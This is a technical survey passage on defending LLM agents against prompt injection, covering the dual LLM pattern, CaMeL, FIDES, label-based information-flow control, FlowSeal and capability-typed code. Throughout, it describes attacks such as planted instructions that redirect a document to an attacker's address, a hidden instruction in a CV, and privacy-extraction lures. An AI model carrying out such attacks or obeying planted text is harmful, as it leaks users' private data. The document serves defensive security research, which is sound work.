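A planner can write the whole plan before the agent reads any data, or choose one action at a time without seeing the results. CaMeL's planner takes the first approach and writes a program, which an interpreter runs line by line, calling the quarantined model whenever a step involves reading. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged about 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches.

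FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, takes the second approach. Its planner requests one action at a time. The program runs the action, stores any untrusted results in variables, and returns the updated history to the planner, which then requests the next action.

A plan written in advance can branch on data that the planner never sees. For example, it can book the Paris hotel if the rating is above 4, and the interpreter tests the rating when it reaches that step. But the planner has to anticipate everything that might happen. This becomes hard when an agent operates a computer through its screen, where plans grow long and about half of their steps are fallbacks that never run.

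Planning one action at a time requires less foresight. The planner can respond to anything the program leaves visible, such as trusted data or a notice that a call failed. But the agent needs a model call for every action, and a planner that sees only a variable's name still can't make decisions that depend on its hidden value.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks this affects. They describe a task by the user's request, the available tools, and the set *D* of states the world might be in at the start, such as every inbox the user might have. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task, where each sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is *data-independent* if

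⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all *d* in *D*.

This means at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turn out to be. If no such sequence exists, the task is *data-dependent*. In the paper's examples, a call that passes a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable contains.

| Request | Steps | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack | Read three emails; send the variable that holds them | Data-independent |
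| Summarize my top three emails and send the summary on Slack | Read three emails; have the quarantined model summarize them; send the variable that holds the summary | Data-independent, but needs a quarantined model |
| If one of my top three emails asks for a meeting, create the calendar event | Read three emails; then either create an event or stop | Data-dependent |

A planner that sees only variables can't reliably handle the third request, because the right action depends on what the emails say. Suppose one inbox contains an email asking for a meeting on Friday at 3pm, and another contains no mention of a meeting. The agent should create an event in the first case and stop in the second, so no single sequence of actions is right for both. But the planner sees the same variable name after the emails are read. It can have the quarantined model check whether anyone has requested a meeting,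 but the answer goes into another variable, so the planner still has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

Costa and colleagues solve this by restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, which the program reveals to the planner. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker can force a yes, but could have achieved much the same by sending a real meeting request. Willison's original proposal made a similar exception, allowing the controller to pass on an answer after checking that it belonged to a fixed set of categories.

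A plan written in advance could also handle the calendar request, with a branch that creates the event only if the quarantined model answers yes. Foerster and colleagues use "data-dependent" more narrowly, for tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the actions themselves, such as a request to complete today's items in a to-do app. The planner can't write branches for items it can't predict, and if it reads the list, whoever wrote the items could influence the plan.

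### How often the planner needs to look

Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 AgentDojo user tasks into these categories. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that are data-independent and need no quarantined model, 51 that are data-independent but need one, and 20 that are data-dependent. Data-dependent tasks make up 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks, but only 2 of the 40 workspace tasks and 2 of the 20 travel tasks.

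A request can name every action and still be data-dependent if the data determine whether the agent should take one of them, as in the calendar example. The banking figure therefore need not conflict with the count by Ma and colleagues, who found just one banking task that leaves the action open.

Costa and colleagues also tested the variable-passing planner on its own, with no quarantined model and no way to look inside variables. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended centralized agent and none against the planner. Utility without attacks, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82% to about 46%. That is still well above the 27% of tasks that require no reading of untrusted text, probably in part because the program hid only the fields that AgentDojo's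 attacks target, and the planner could read everything else.

The loss can be total when the untrusted text describes the job itself. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug-fixing agent. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so the report is untrusted. A planner that can't read it has to guess what is wrong in a repository that may contain thousands of files.

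*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this split on 232 debugging tasks with attacks planted in the bug reports. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. In the split version, the planner could read and edit the code, while the quarantined model read the report and could send nothing back. This version stopped every attack but fixed no bugs.

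Both groups responded by letting a little information reach the planner. Jacob and colleagues allow numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a free-text instruction, but they acknowledge that false information can still mislead the planner. Hu and colleagues allow short written hints, which preserve more utility but come with no formal guarantee.

### The dual LLM pattern among six

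Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere include Willison's design among six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, through tool results | Tasks in which the model must read what a tool returns |
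| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | The arguments of those calls | Choosing actions in light of the results |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no; a second step combines the values | How the agent treats the attacker's own document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
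| Dual LLM | A planner directs a quarantined model and handles its answers as variables | The values in the variables | The planner's ability to reason about what the data mean |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles | Rewriting the program in light of the data |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt after turning it into, say, a database query | The query | Answers that draw on other details in the prompt |

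Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, and code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses, is the most extreme form of that pattern. Choosing the tools before reading anything is a looser version of plan-then-execute, because it fixes which tools the agent may use but not the order or number of calls. A centralized agent can also do this. Context-minimization mainly addresses malicious instructions in the user's own prompt, such as text that a customer pastes into a shop's chatbot to get a discount.

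How much a pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the application. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to have little effect in most cases, because the contents of a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Few workspace tasks in AgentDojo are data-dependent, which supports this expectation. The plan still needs to be flexible. For example, a request to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday requires a loop over a list of people whom the planner can't name in advance.

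An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If the model never receives the query results, it can't check whether they answer the question or decide whether to run another query.

A fixed plan can also be less safe than it looks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that organises a user's files and commits to using only `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. A planted instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They prefer to give each file to its own quarantined model, which may answer only with yes, no, or a category chosen in advance. A malicious file can then cause the assistant to misplace that file but can't affect the others.

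Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects to building the dual LLM split into an agent's architecture, as CaMeL and FIDES do, and calls this "a rigid design choice".

Software engineering is one of the hardest cases, because a coding agent learns much of what it needs from other people's documentation and code. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts this material into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent sees only that description, which contains no explanations or examples. In a blog post, Willison (2025) questions whether even this is safe. An attacker could name a function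 `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which fits the limit and suggests running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation.

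## Labels that follow data through an agent

To stop someone from stealing Bob's document with a false address, the program has to record that the address came from a file other people can edit. It can do this with *information-flow control*, which means attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label over to everything derived from that data, and checking the labels before running a tool call.

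### Labels, their order and the join

The mathematics of these labels comes from Dorothy Denning's *A lattice model of secure information flow* (1976). It needs a set of labels, an order on them, and a way to combine them. We write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ if data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. The *join* of two labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. When a program computes a value from several inputs, the value gets the join of their labels. Labels ordered in this way form a lattice.

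Costa and colleagues use one label for integrity and another for confidentiality. The simplest integrity labels are trusted and untrusted, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted document, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. Combining the two gives

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted,

so a report that draws on both the company's accounts and a stranger's email is untrusted.

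A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two files:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A shorter list is more restrictive, so a join can remove readers but never add them. In practice each value has both labels, for example (untrusted, {B, C}), and the program joins each part separately.

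Someone has to supply the initial labels. For an email, the permitted readers could be the sender and the recipients, although this misses anyone who received a forwarded copy. The sender's address may count as trusted if the mail server authenticates it, but the subject and body remain untrusted. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that some labels already exist, since company mail servers mark outside messages as external and office software lets people classify documents by sensitivity.

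Researchers disagree about what to do with data that has no label. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving it the most restrictive label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives it the most permissive one, public and trusted, so a source that the developer forgets to label is fully trusted. *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of the sources whose labels are still unknown. A classifier can assign a label later, but only up to a limit the developer declared in advance, which prevents an unvetted classifier from labeling suspect data as safe.

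The method fails when a label is wrong. In one of Zhong and colleagues' test cases, text the user had written contained a possible injection. The system did not track the text because it was labeled as trusted.

### Taint tracking with a single model

Labels can also be used in the centralized design, with only one model. The program keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it as data arrives, a technique called *taint tracking*. The conversation starts as trusted and public. Whenever a tool result enters the prompt, the program joins the result's label to the conversation's label. Because the program can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced the model's next tool call, it gives the call and all its arguments the conversation's label.

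Before running a call, the program checks it against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- **Consequential actions:** the program runs a call with real consequences, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the program sends data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader.

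The confidentiality policy does not prevent hijacking, but it limits the damage, since even a hijacked agent can't send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The policy on consequential actions, used alone, lets an agent send private data to an outsider if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user must then have wanted the data sent.

The policy on consequential actions is very restrictive for a centralized agent. Once the agent reads the meeting notes, the conversation and every later call are untrusted. The program refuses to send Bob's document even if nobody has tampered with the notes. Joining more data can't make the conversation trusted again, so one web page read at the start of a task blocks consequential actions until the end. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with no attacker present, turning on the policies cut the centralized agent's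 utility from 98.8% to 37.5%.

Splitting the models makes the same labels less restrictive. If the program stores the notes in a variable, the variable is untrusted but the planner's conversation remains trusted. Each argument of a call can then have its own label. A policy for sending messages can require a trusted decision to send and a trusted choice of recipient, while allowing the message to contain untrusted text from a web search. With a single model, the program can't make this distinction, because the recipient and the message come from the same untrusted conversation.

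### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES adds labels to the variable-passing design. It works as follows:

1. The program runs a tool and receives a result with a label on each field.
2. It compares each field's label with the conversation's. If adding the field would leave the conversation's label unchanged, the planner sees the field. Otherwise the program stores the field in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
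3. When the planner requests a tool call, the program replaces any variable names with the stored values and their labels, then checks the policy. It runs the call if the policy allows it. In the AgentDojo tests, the program reported a refusal to the planner, which could then try something else.
4. If a step involves reading hidden text, the planner sends a question, a list of variables and an output schema to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the conversation's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read.
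5. If the planner needs the answer to choose its next action, it can call a tool named `inspect`. This puts the value into the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's.

Willison's original design hid every tool result from the planner. FIDES hides only those that would change the conversation's label, so the planner sees more without weakening security. For example, one banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any untrusted text. This complied with the policy, although the researchers had expected the policy to block the task.

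The output schema limits how much an attacker can pass to the planner. The software that runs the quarantined model allows it to produce only tokens that fit the schema, a technique called constrained decoding. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and free text has no fixed limit. FIDES adds a value's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. Accepting the yes or no is a form of *endorsement*, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

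The type doesn't record how many answers the planner has seen, because the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, so a developer worried about this would need a separate limit on the number of questions.

### The calendar task, with labels

The labels change as FIDES carries out the earlier request to create a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting:

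| Step | New variable | The conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | `$EMAILS`, untrusted text | Trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting | `$ANSWER`, untrusted yes or no | Trusted |
| Inspect `$ANSWER` | None | Untrusted, but only through a yes or no |
| Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | `$DETAILS`, untrusted structured text | Unchanged |
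| Create the event from `$DETAILS` | None | Unchanged |

The strict policy on consequential actions blocks the last step because the conversation is no longer trusted and neither are the event's details. To complete the task, the developer needs a weaker policy that lets a yes-or-no answer influence the action and allows untrusted text in a calendar entry. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. But they left constrained decoding out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks. The published scores for FIDES therefore don't measure how well typed answers work in practice.

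### Bob's address under the policies

Suppose that the user, Bob and the attacker can all read and edit the meeting notes, but only the user and Bob may read Bob's document. The agent takes the document's name from the notes, so the fetched document carries the notes' label as well as its own. It is therefore untrusted, and its permitted readers are {user, Bob, attacker} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user, Bob}. The address also comes from the notes, so it is untrusted even if it is correct. The planner has not read the notes, so its conversation is still trusted.

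| Policy for sending the email | Bob's real address | The attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| The call and all arguments must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The call and the recipient must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The recipient must be a permitted reader | Allowed | Blocked |
| The recipient must be a permitted reader, or the conversation must be trusted | Allowed | Allowed |

The policies that require a trusted recipient prevent the theft, but they also block the user's legitimate request. An integrity label shows where an address came from, not whether it is correct. To complete the request, the agent would have to get the address from a trusted contact list or ask the user to confirm it.

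The confidentiality policy allows the email to Bob and blocks the one to the other address only because the document's label already lists Bob as a permitted reader. But people often email a document to someone because that person doesn't have access to it. If the user were the only permitted reader, the policy would block the email to Bob too.

The last row of the table is essentially the policy that Costa and colleagues used for email in their AgentDojo tests. Its trust check uses the label on the conversation, not the labels on the arguments. Because FIDES has hidden the notes, the conversation is trusted and the document goes to the attacker. The same policy would stop a centralized agent from making this mistake, since reading the notes would already have made its conversation untrusted. Hiding data gives the planner more freedom to act, and an attacker who controls an argument can exploit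 that freedom if the policy doesn't check argument labels. The AgentDojo tests did not expose this gap, as the researchers found no successful attack on FIDES that they considered genuine when the policies were on.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called *explicit secrecy*. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two possible states of the world differ only in their secret data. Let *g* be the combined effect of the particular tool calls the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires that

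if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

If the agent had made the same calls with different secrets, the public data would have been the same. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public message, directly or through a chain of variables.

The definition holds *g* fixed, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. In the calendar task, someone who can see the user's calendar can tell from a new event that one of the emails asked for a meeting, even if the event's text reveals nothing. The proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

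Noninterference is a stronger property that would rule out leaks through the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues decided against enforcing it because that would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after any call that might read a secret. An assistant that had opened the user's inbox could no longer do much. They note the same compromise in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones.

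The remaining leak is more serious when an attacker can pass more information through the agent's choices. A language model can turn data into actions much more freely than a conventional program, which has a limited number of branches written by its developer. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that explicit secrecy is weakest in this situation, because an attacker can leak data efficiently through control flow.

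*SPA* uses a stricter rule. Its planner writes a plan with explicit branches, and a verifier goes through the plan carrying an extra label, *pc*, for the circumstances in which each step runs. At a branch with condition *p*, the label becomes

*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ λ(*p*),

where λ(*p*) is the combined label of the data in the condition. Every step inside the branch inherits this label. If a private email determines whether the agent creates an event, the event is as restricted as the email, even if its text is harmless. The verifier would reject the step if other people could see the calendar. SPA thus blocks a leak that FIDES permits, but it also blocks more of what users ask for.

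### Less restrictive labels for model output

Taint tracking assumes that everything in the prompt influences everything the model writes. This is safe, but labels become more restrictive with each step until they are useless, a problem known as label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an end state in which every piece of data is labelled "everything". Several groups have therefore tried to work out which inputs actually affected an output.

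Siddiqui and colleagues remove documents and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns one trusted page and one untrusted page that both give the figure. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on all the documents to get an answer.
2. Remove the documents with the most restrictive labels and measure how much less likely the model is to produce that answer.
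3. If the drop is within a chosen tolerance λ, run the model again on the remaining documents. Return only the new answer, with the less restrictive label.

The third step makes the method safe. An attacker might make the program wrongly estimate that an untrusted page had no influence, but the program generates the final answer without that page, so the error can only make the answer worse. In 20 test conversations where the trusted source was sufficient, the method found the better label 17 times with a small Llama 2 model and 19 times with a large one. The method requires extra model calls, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of documents if many labels are incomparable. With only trusted and untrusted labels, the search is short.

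Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to a centralized agent. Before each action, a *screener* selects the parts of the conversation that seem relevant. The program joins their labels and removes from the prompt any text with a label more restrictive than the result. The model then uses the remaining text to choose a tool call. If the call breaks a policy, the program asks the user. They built one screener from a language model and another from a small network that analyses attention, a measure of how strongly a model's output draws on each part of its input. As with Siddiqui's method, a mistaken screener can't break the policy, because the model never sees the removed text.

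On AgentDojo, this system stopped every attack that violated its policies. Under attack, it lost less than 1% of utility with the language-model screener and about 3% with the attention screener, but used roughly twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Utility on Slack tasks fell to 22% and 33%, because many of these tasks require the agent to act on what it finds on untrusted websites.

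Better tracking can't help when a request requires the agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients, the website determines what the agent buys. An accurate label will mark the purchase as untrusted, and someone must decide whether to allow it. The benchmark skipped such calls instead of asking a user to confirm them, so confirmations would have recovered some of the lost utility.

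Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence in bits instead of using a yes-or-no label. Their method slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and calculates how much the model's probabilities for the next token shift. Near a given prompt, it approximates the model as a noisy channel *Y* = *AU* + *N*, where *U* is a random change to the passage, *A* describes how sensitive the output is to it, and *N* is noise. If τ is the size of the changes and *I* is the identity matrix, the channel transmits

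½ log det(*I* + τ*AA*ᵀ).

In one example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text. The program can then pass only the influential passages to another model to judge. A small judge using this method matched or beat GPT-5.5 at detecting violations, at up to 81 times lower cost.

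A computer-checked proof shows that the measure does not underestimate the flow of information, but only for small changes around a fixed prompt, and an attacker can rewrite an entire passage. A mistake is also more serious here than in the methods that remove text, because an influential passage that the measurement misses has still shaped the agent's action.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a narrower approach called Agent-Sentry, which tracks only whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive tool arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using better evidence about the sources. For example, if a software project signed its documentation, a coding agent might be able to trust it more than an anonymous web page.

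### Private data that leaks without an injection

Agents can also leak private data when nobody has planted an instruction. In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested agents that hold confidential records and deal with outsiders. In their running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to find it out. The researchers designed three ways for her to do so:

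- **Collaborative workspace lure:** Emily creates a shared page about Mark's care and invites Jane's agent to fill in its section.
- **Semantic obfuscation:** Emily lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The facts that remain are true.
- **Channel decoupling:** Emily emails the agent to reply only with the word "completed", while a shared page tells it to write out the details there.

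The researchers tried these attacks on an agent prompted to verify the identity of anyone requesting information and obtain the owner's consent. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3% of the sensitive items from this agent. The new ones did far better because the agent didn't recognise them as requests for information.

The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in ordinary code. It gives protected records the highest label, outside recipients the lowest, and the agent's working memory a label in between. FlowSeal intercepts every call the agent makes to write or share something. It allows messages to people the owner has approved and blocks messages to people on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate model checks whether the proposed text reveals anything from the protected records. This model receives only the records and the text, so it isn't exposed to Emily's framing of the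 task.

| Measure | Prompt defence | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Items leaked, collaborative workspace lure | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked, semantic obfuscation | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Items leaked, channel decoupling | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, semantic obfuscation extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with a different model-based defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal. This attack leaks information through what the agent chooses to delete, so explicit secrecy alone would not rule it out.

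In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code checks the labels before each call. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and they mistakenly dismiss it for leaving policy enforcement to the model.

FlowSeal depends heavily on a separate model to decide what the agent may send. When the researchers replaced that model with an automatic refusal, leaks in the workspace attack stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. This was due to label creep, in which everything the agent writes after reading a protected record has a label too restrictive for an outsider. When they replaced the model with automatic approval, utility rose to 79.4% and leaks to 24.9%. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but the confidentiality proof makes an exception for the model's mistakes.

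FlowSeal also withholds information that the owner is willing to share. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the agent asking for consent less often.

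## Plans written as code and values that carry permissions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks data while running the planner's program. Every value in the program carries tags called *capabilities*. This is an unusual use of the word, which has an older meaning in computer security.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

In the classical sense, a capability is an unforgeable token that grants a specific right, such as the right to write to a particular file. A program can write to the file only if it holds the token, and knowing the file's name isn't enough. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

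In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) explains the need for such tokens with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had given a compiler permission to write to any file in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

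Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with both the user's authority and its own, and couldn't specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. The token identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a user with no right to write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

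A centralized agent is in much the same position as the compiler, which is why David C calls the model a confusable deputy. The agent has the user's authority to send email, but the destination comes from text in the meeting notes, and nothing ties the authority to that destination.

In CaMeL, a capability is a tag on a value. Willison explains that it can record where the value came from and who may read it. A separate policy uses the tag to decide whether a tool may run with that value as an argument. The tag itself gives its holder no right to do anything, so a CaMeL capability is much closer to the labels of information-flow control than to Hardy's tokens.

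### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL's planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that doesn't let it define functions or use recursion. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well. A custom interpreter breaks the program into a tree of operations and runs them one at a time, so it can record which values went into each result.

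For Bob's document, the planner might write something like this, in the style of a shorter example from Willison:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes(person="Bob")
name = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the name of the document Bob asked for",
    notes, output_schema=str)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Bob's email address",
    notes, output_schema=EmailStr)
document = fetch_document(name)
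send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="The document you asked for",
    attachment=document)
```

The planner finishes writing this program before the agent opens the notes. Each call to `query_quarantined_llm` goes to the quarantined model, and the schema `EmailStr` requires the answer to be an email address.

CaMeL's planner writes code to handle tool outputs it hasn't seen, so it has to know their structure in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the structure by looking at the output. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this information, so Peters-Gill and colleagues, like CaMeL's designers before them, had to add a full specification of what each tool returns to get reasonable results.

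Suppose again that the user, Bob and the attacker can all read and edit the notes, but only the user and Bob may read the document. The values then carry these tags:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting-notes file | User, Bob, attacker |
| `name` and `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, attacker |
| `document` | The document store, and the notes file that supplied its name | User, Bob |
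| The subject line | The planner's own program | Anyone |

Before running a tool, the interpreter consults that tool's policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes each policy as a Python function. The function can examine the arguments, their capabilities, and the capabilities of the values they came from.

### Where the false address stops

In Willison's example, the system can always read an email, but it sends one without interruption only if the user's policies treat the recipient's address as known and trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the email.

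The attacker's address therefore reaches the last statement of the program. The policy then flags the recipient as unknown, and the user sees a request to approve the address. The theft fails if the user refuses, but a user who approves without looking would still send the document to the attacker.

The policy checks the address itself as well as its source, so Bob's real address passes if it is already known, even though it came from the same untrusted file.

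As Peters-Gill and colleagues note, CaMeL can also enforce the earlier rule that the recipient must be a permitted reader. The two rules have different weaknesses, which become clear if the attacker makes other changes to the notes:

| What the notes contain | Recipient must be known | Recipient must be a permitted reader |
|---|---|---|
| The correct details | Sends | Sends |
| An outsider's address | Asks the user | Refuses |
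| The address of a known colleague who may not read the document | Sends | Refuses |
| The name of a private file that Bob may not read | Sends it to Bob | Refuses |
| The name of another file that Bob may read | Sends the wrong file | Sends the wrong file |

The rule about readers protects against an attacker who is already in the user's contacts, but the rule about known recipients does not. Neither rule can be used to determine which of two permitted documents Bob asked for.

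These policies protect the data flow. Even with no policies at all, CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out.

### Conditions and endorsements

CaMeL also tracks data that affects an action without appearing in it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that emails an outsider only if a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. The email's arrival would reveal that the balance is high. FIDES permits this kind of leak, but CaMeL treats the email as dependent on the balance and blocks it. CaMeL's tracking still has gaps, including one involving branches that the program doesn't take.

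Garby and colleagues propose another way to handle requests that rely on an untrusted source. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The planner in their agent, Randori, can write an explicit endorsement into its code that relabels the payment details as trusted. It does this before any outside data can influence the decision, and a reviewer can find the exception by reading the code.

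This would allow Bob's request too, since the user told the agent to take the address from the notes. But a planner that endorses whatever address the notes contain would also endorse one planted by an attacker. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that overusing endorsements could let injections through.

### TypeGuard: rules written as Haskell types

CaMeL checks values while the program runs. Some other systems also use types to check the code before it runs. A type describes the kind of value a piece of code produces, and a *type checker* rejects code whose parts don't fit together, such as code that multiplies a name by a date. In some programming languages, a type can also describe what the code is able to do to the outside world.

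In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use Haskell, a language of this kind. Their system, ELBA, was originally called TypeGuard. In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must be a real record from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer provides separate functions to search DBLP, fetch an entry, and add an entry to the bibliography file.

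The fetching function returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. The agent's code has no other way to create such a value, so it can't pass in a citation that the model made up. To prevent the code from bypassing the three functions with Haskell's standard `writeFile` command, the developer requires code of type `BibIO`, which allows only the effects of those functions. Haskell records outside effects in a program's type, so using `writeFile` anywhere gives the program a different type.

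If the type checker rejects the code, the model receives the error and tries again. Nothing runs until the code passes. The agent can still sort the entries, remove duplicates or pick the earliest paper, because those computations have no outside effects.

TypeGuard can also express capabilities in the classical sense. Its functions for reading and writing files require a `Path`, an unforgeable token that gives access to one folder and its contents. Agent code that asks for `/etc/passwd` by name fails the type check because a name is only text. If the code starts from a valid token and adds `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder, it passes the type check, but the library stops it at run time. With tokens like these, the user at Tymshare couldn't have redirected the compiler's output by typing the name of the billing file.

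Many coding agents instead compare shell commands with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. Zhou and colleagues point to a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a command had several parts joined by `&&`, the agent checked only the first part against the list of forbidden commands.

TypeGuard uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. LIO keeps a *current label* that summarises everything a computation has read so far, much like the conversation's label in taint tracking. If the code reads a web page from an untrusted site and then tries to write to a place that requires trusted data, LIO raises an error at run time. The type ensures that the agent's code can act only through functions that perform this check.

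An agent can also have a sub-agent read untrusted data in a separate computation, which returns its answer in a sealed wrapper. The main agent's label stays the same unless the main agent opens the wrapper. In the paper's example, a function for sending direct messages has the type

`sendDM :: User -> Labeled DCLabel Message -> DC ()`.

The function for sending messages takes an ordinary value for the recipient and a wrapped one for the message, so the main agent can send a message without reading it. If an email function worked the same way, an address taken from Bob's notes couldn't be used as the recipient, because it would still be wrapped. The agent could unwrap the address, but that would make the agent's own label untrusted, and the function could then refuse to send anything.

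### tacit: tracking what code can reach

Odersky and colleagues built tacit on Scala 3, using an experimental feature called capture checking. A capability here is an ordinary program object, such as a file handle, that lets the code holding it perform some action. Capture checking adds to each value's type a list of the capabilities the value may use. If a function writes to a file `f`, its type lists `f`. A function with an empty list is *pure*, meaning it can't write to a file, contact a website or have any other outside effect.

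tacit uses this to let an agent work with secrets it can't see. In one scenario, the agent has to compare a set of confidential contracts and summarise what has changed. The contracts arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents only with pure functions, and the result stays wrapped. Code that tries to copy a contract to an ordinary file while transforming it doesn't compile. To write the summary, the code passes the wrapped text to a separate, trusted language model, whose answer comes back wrapped too. When the code prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

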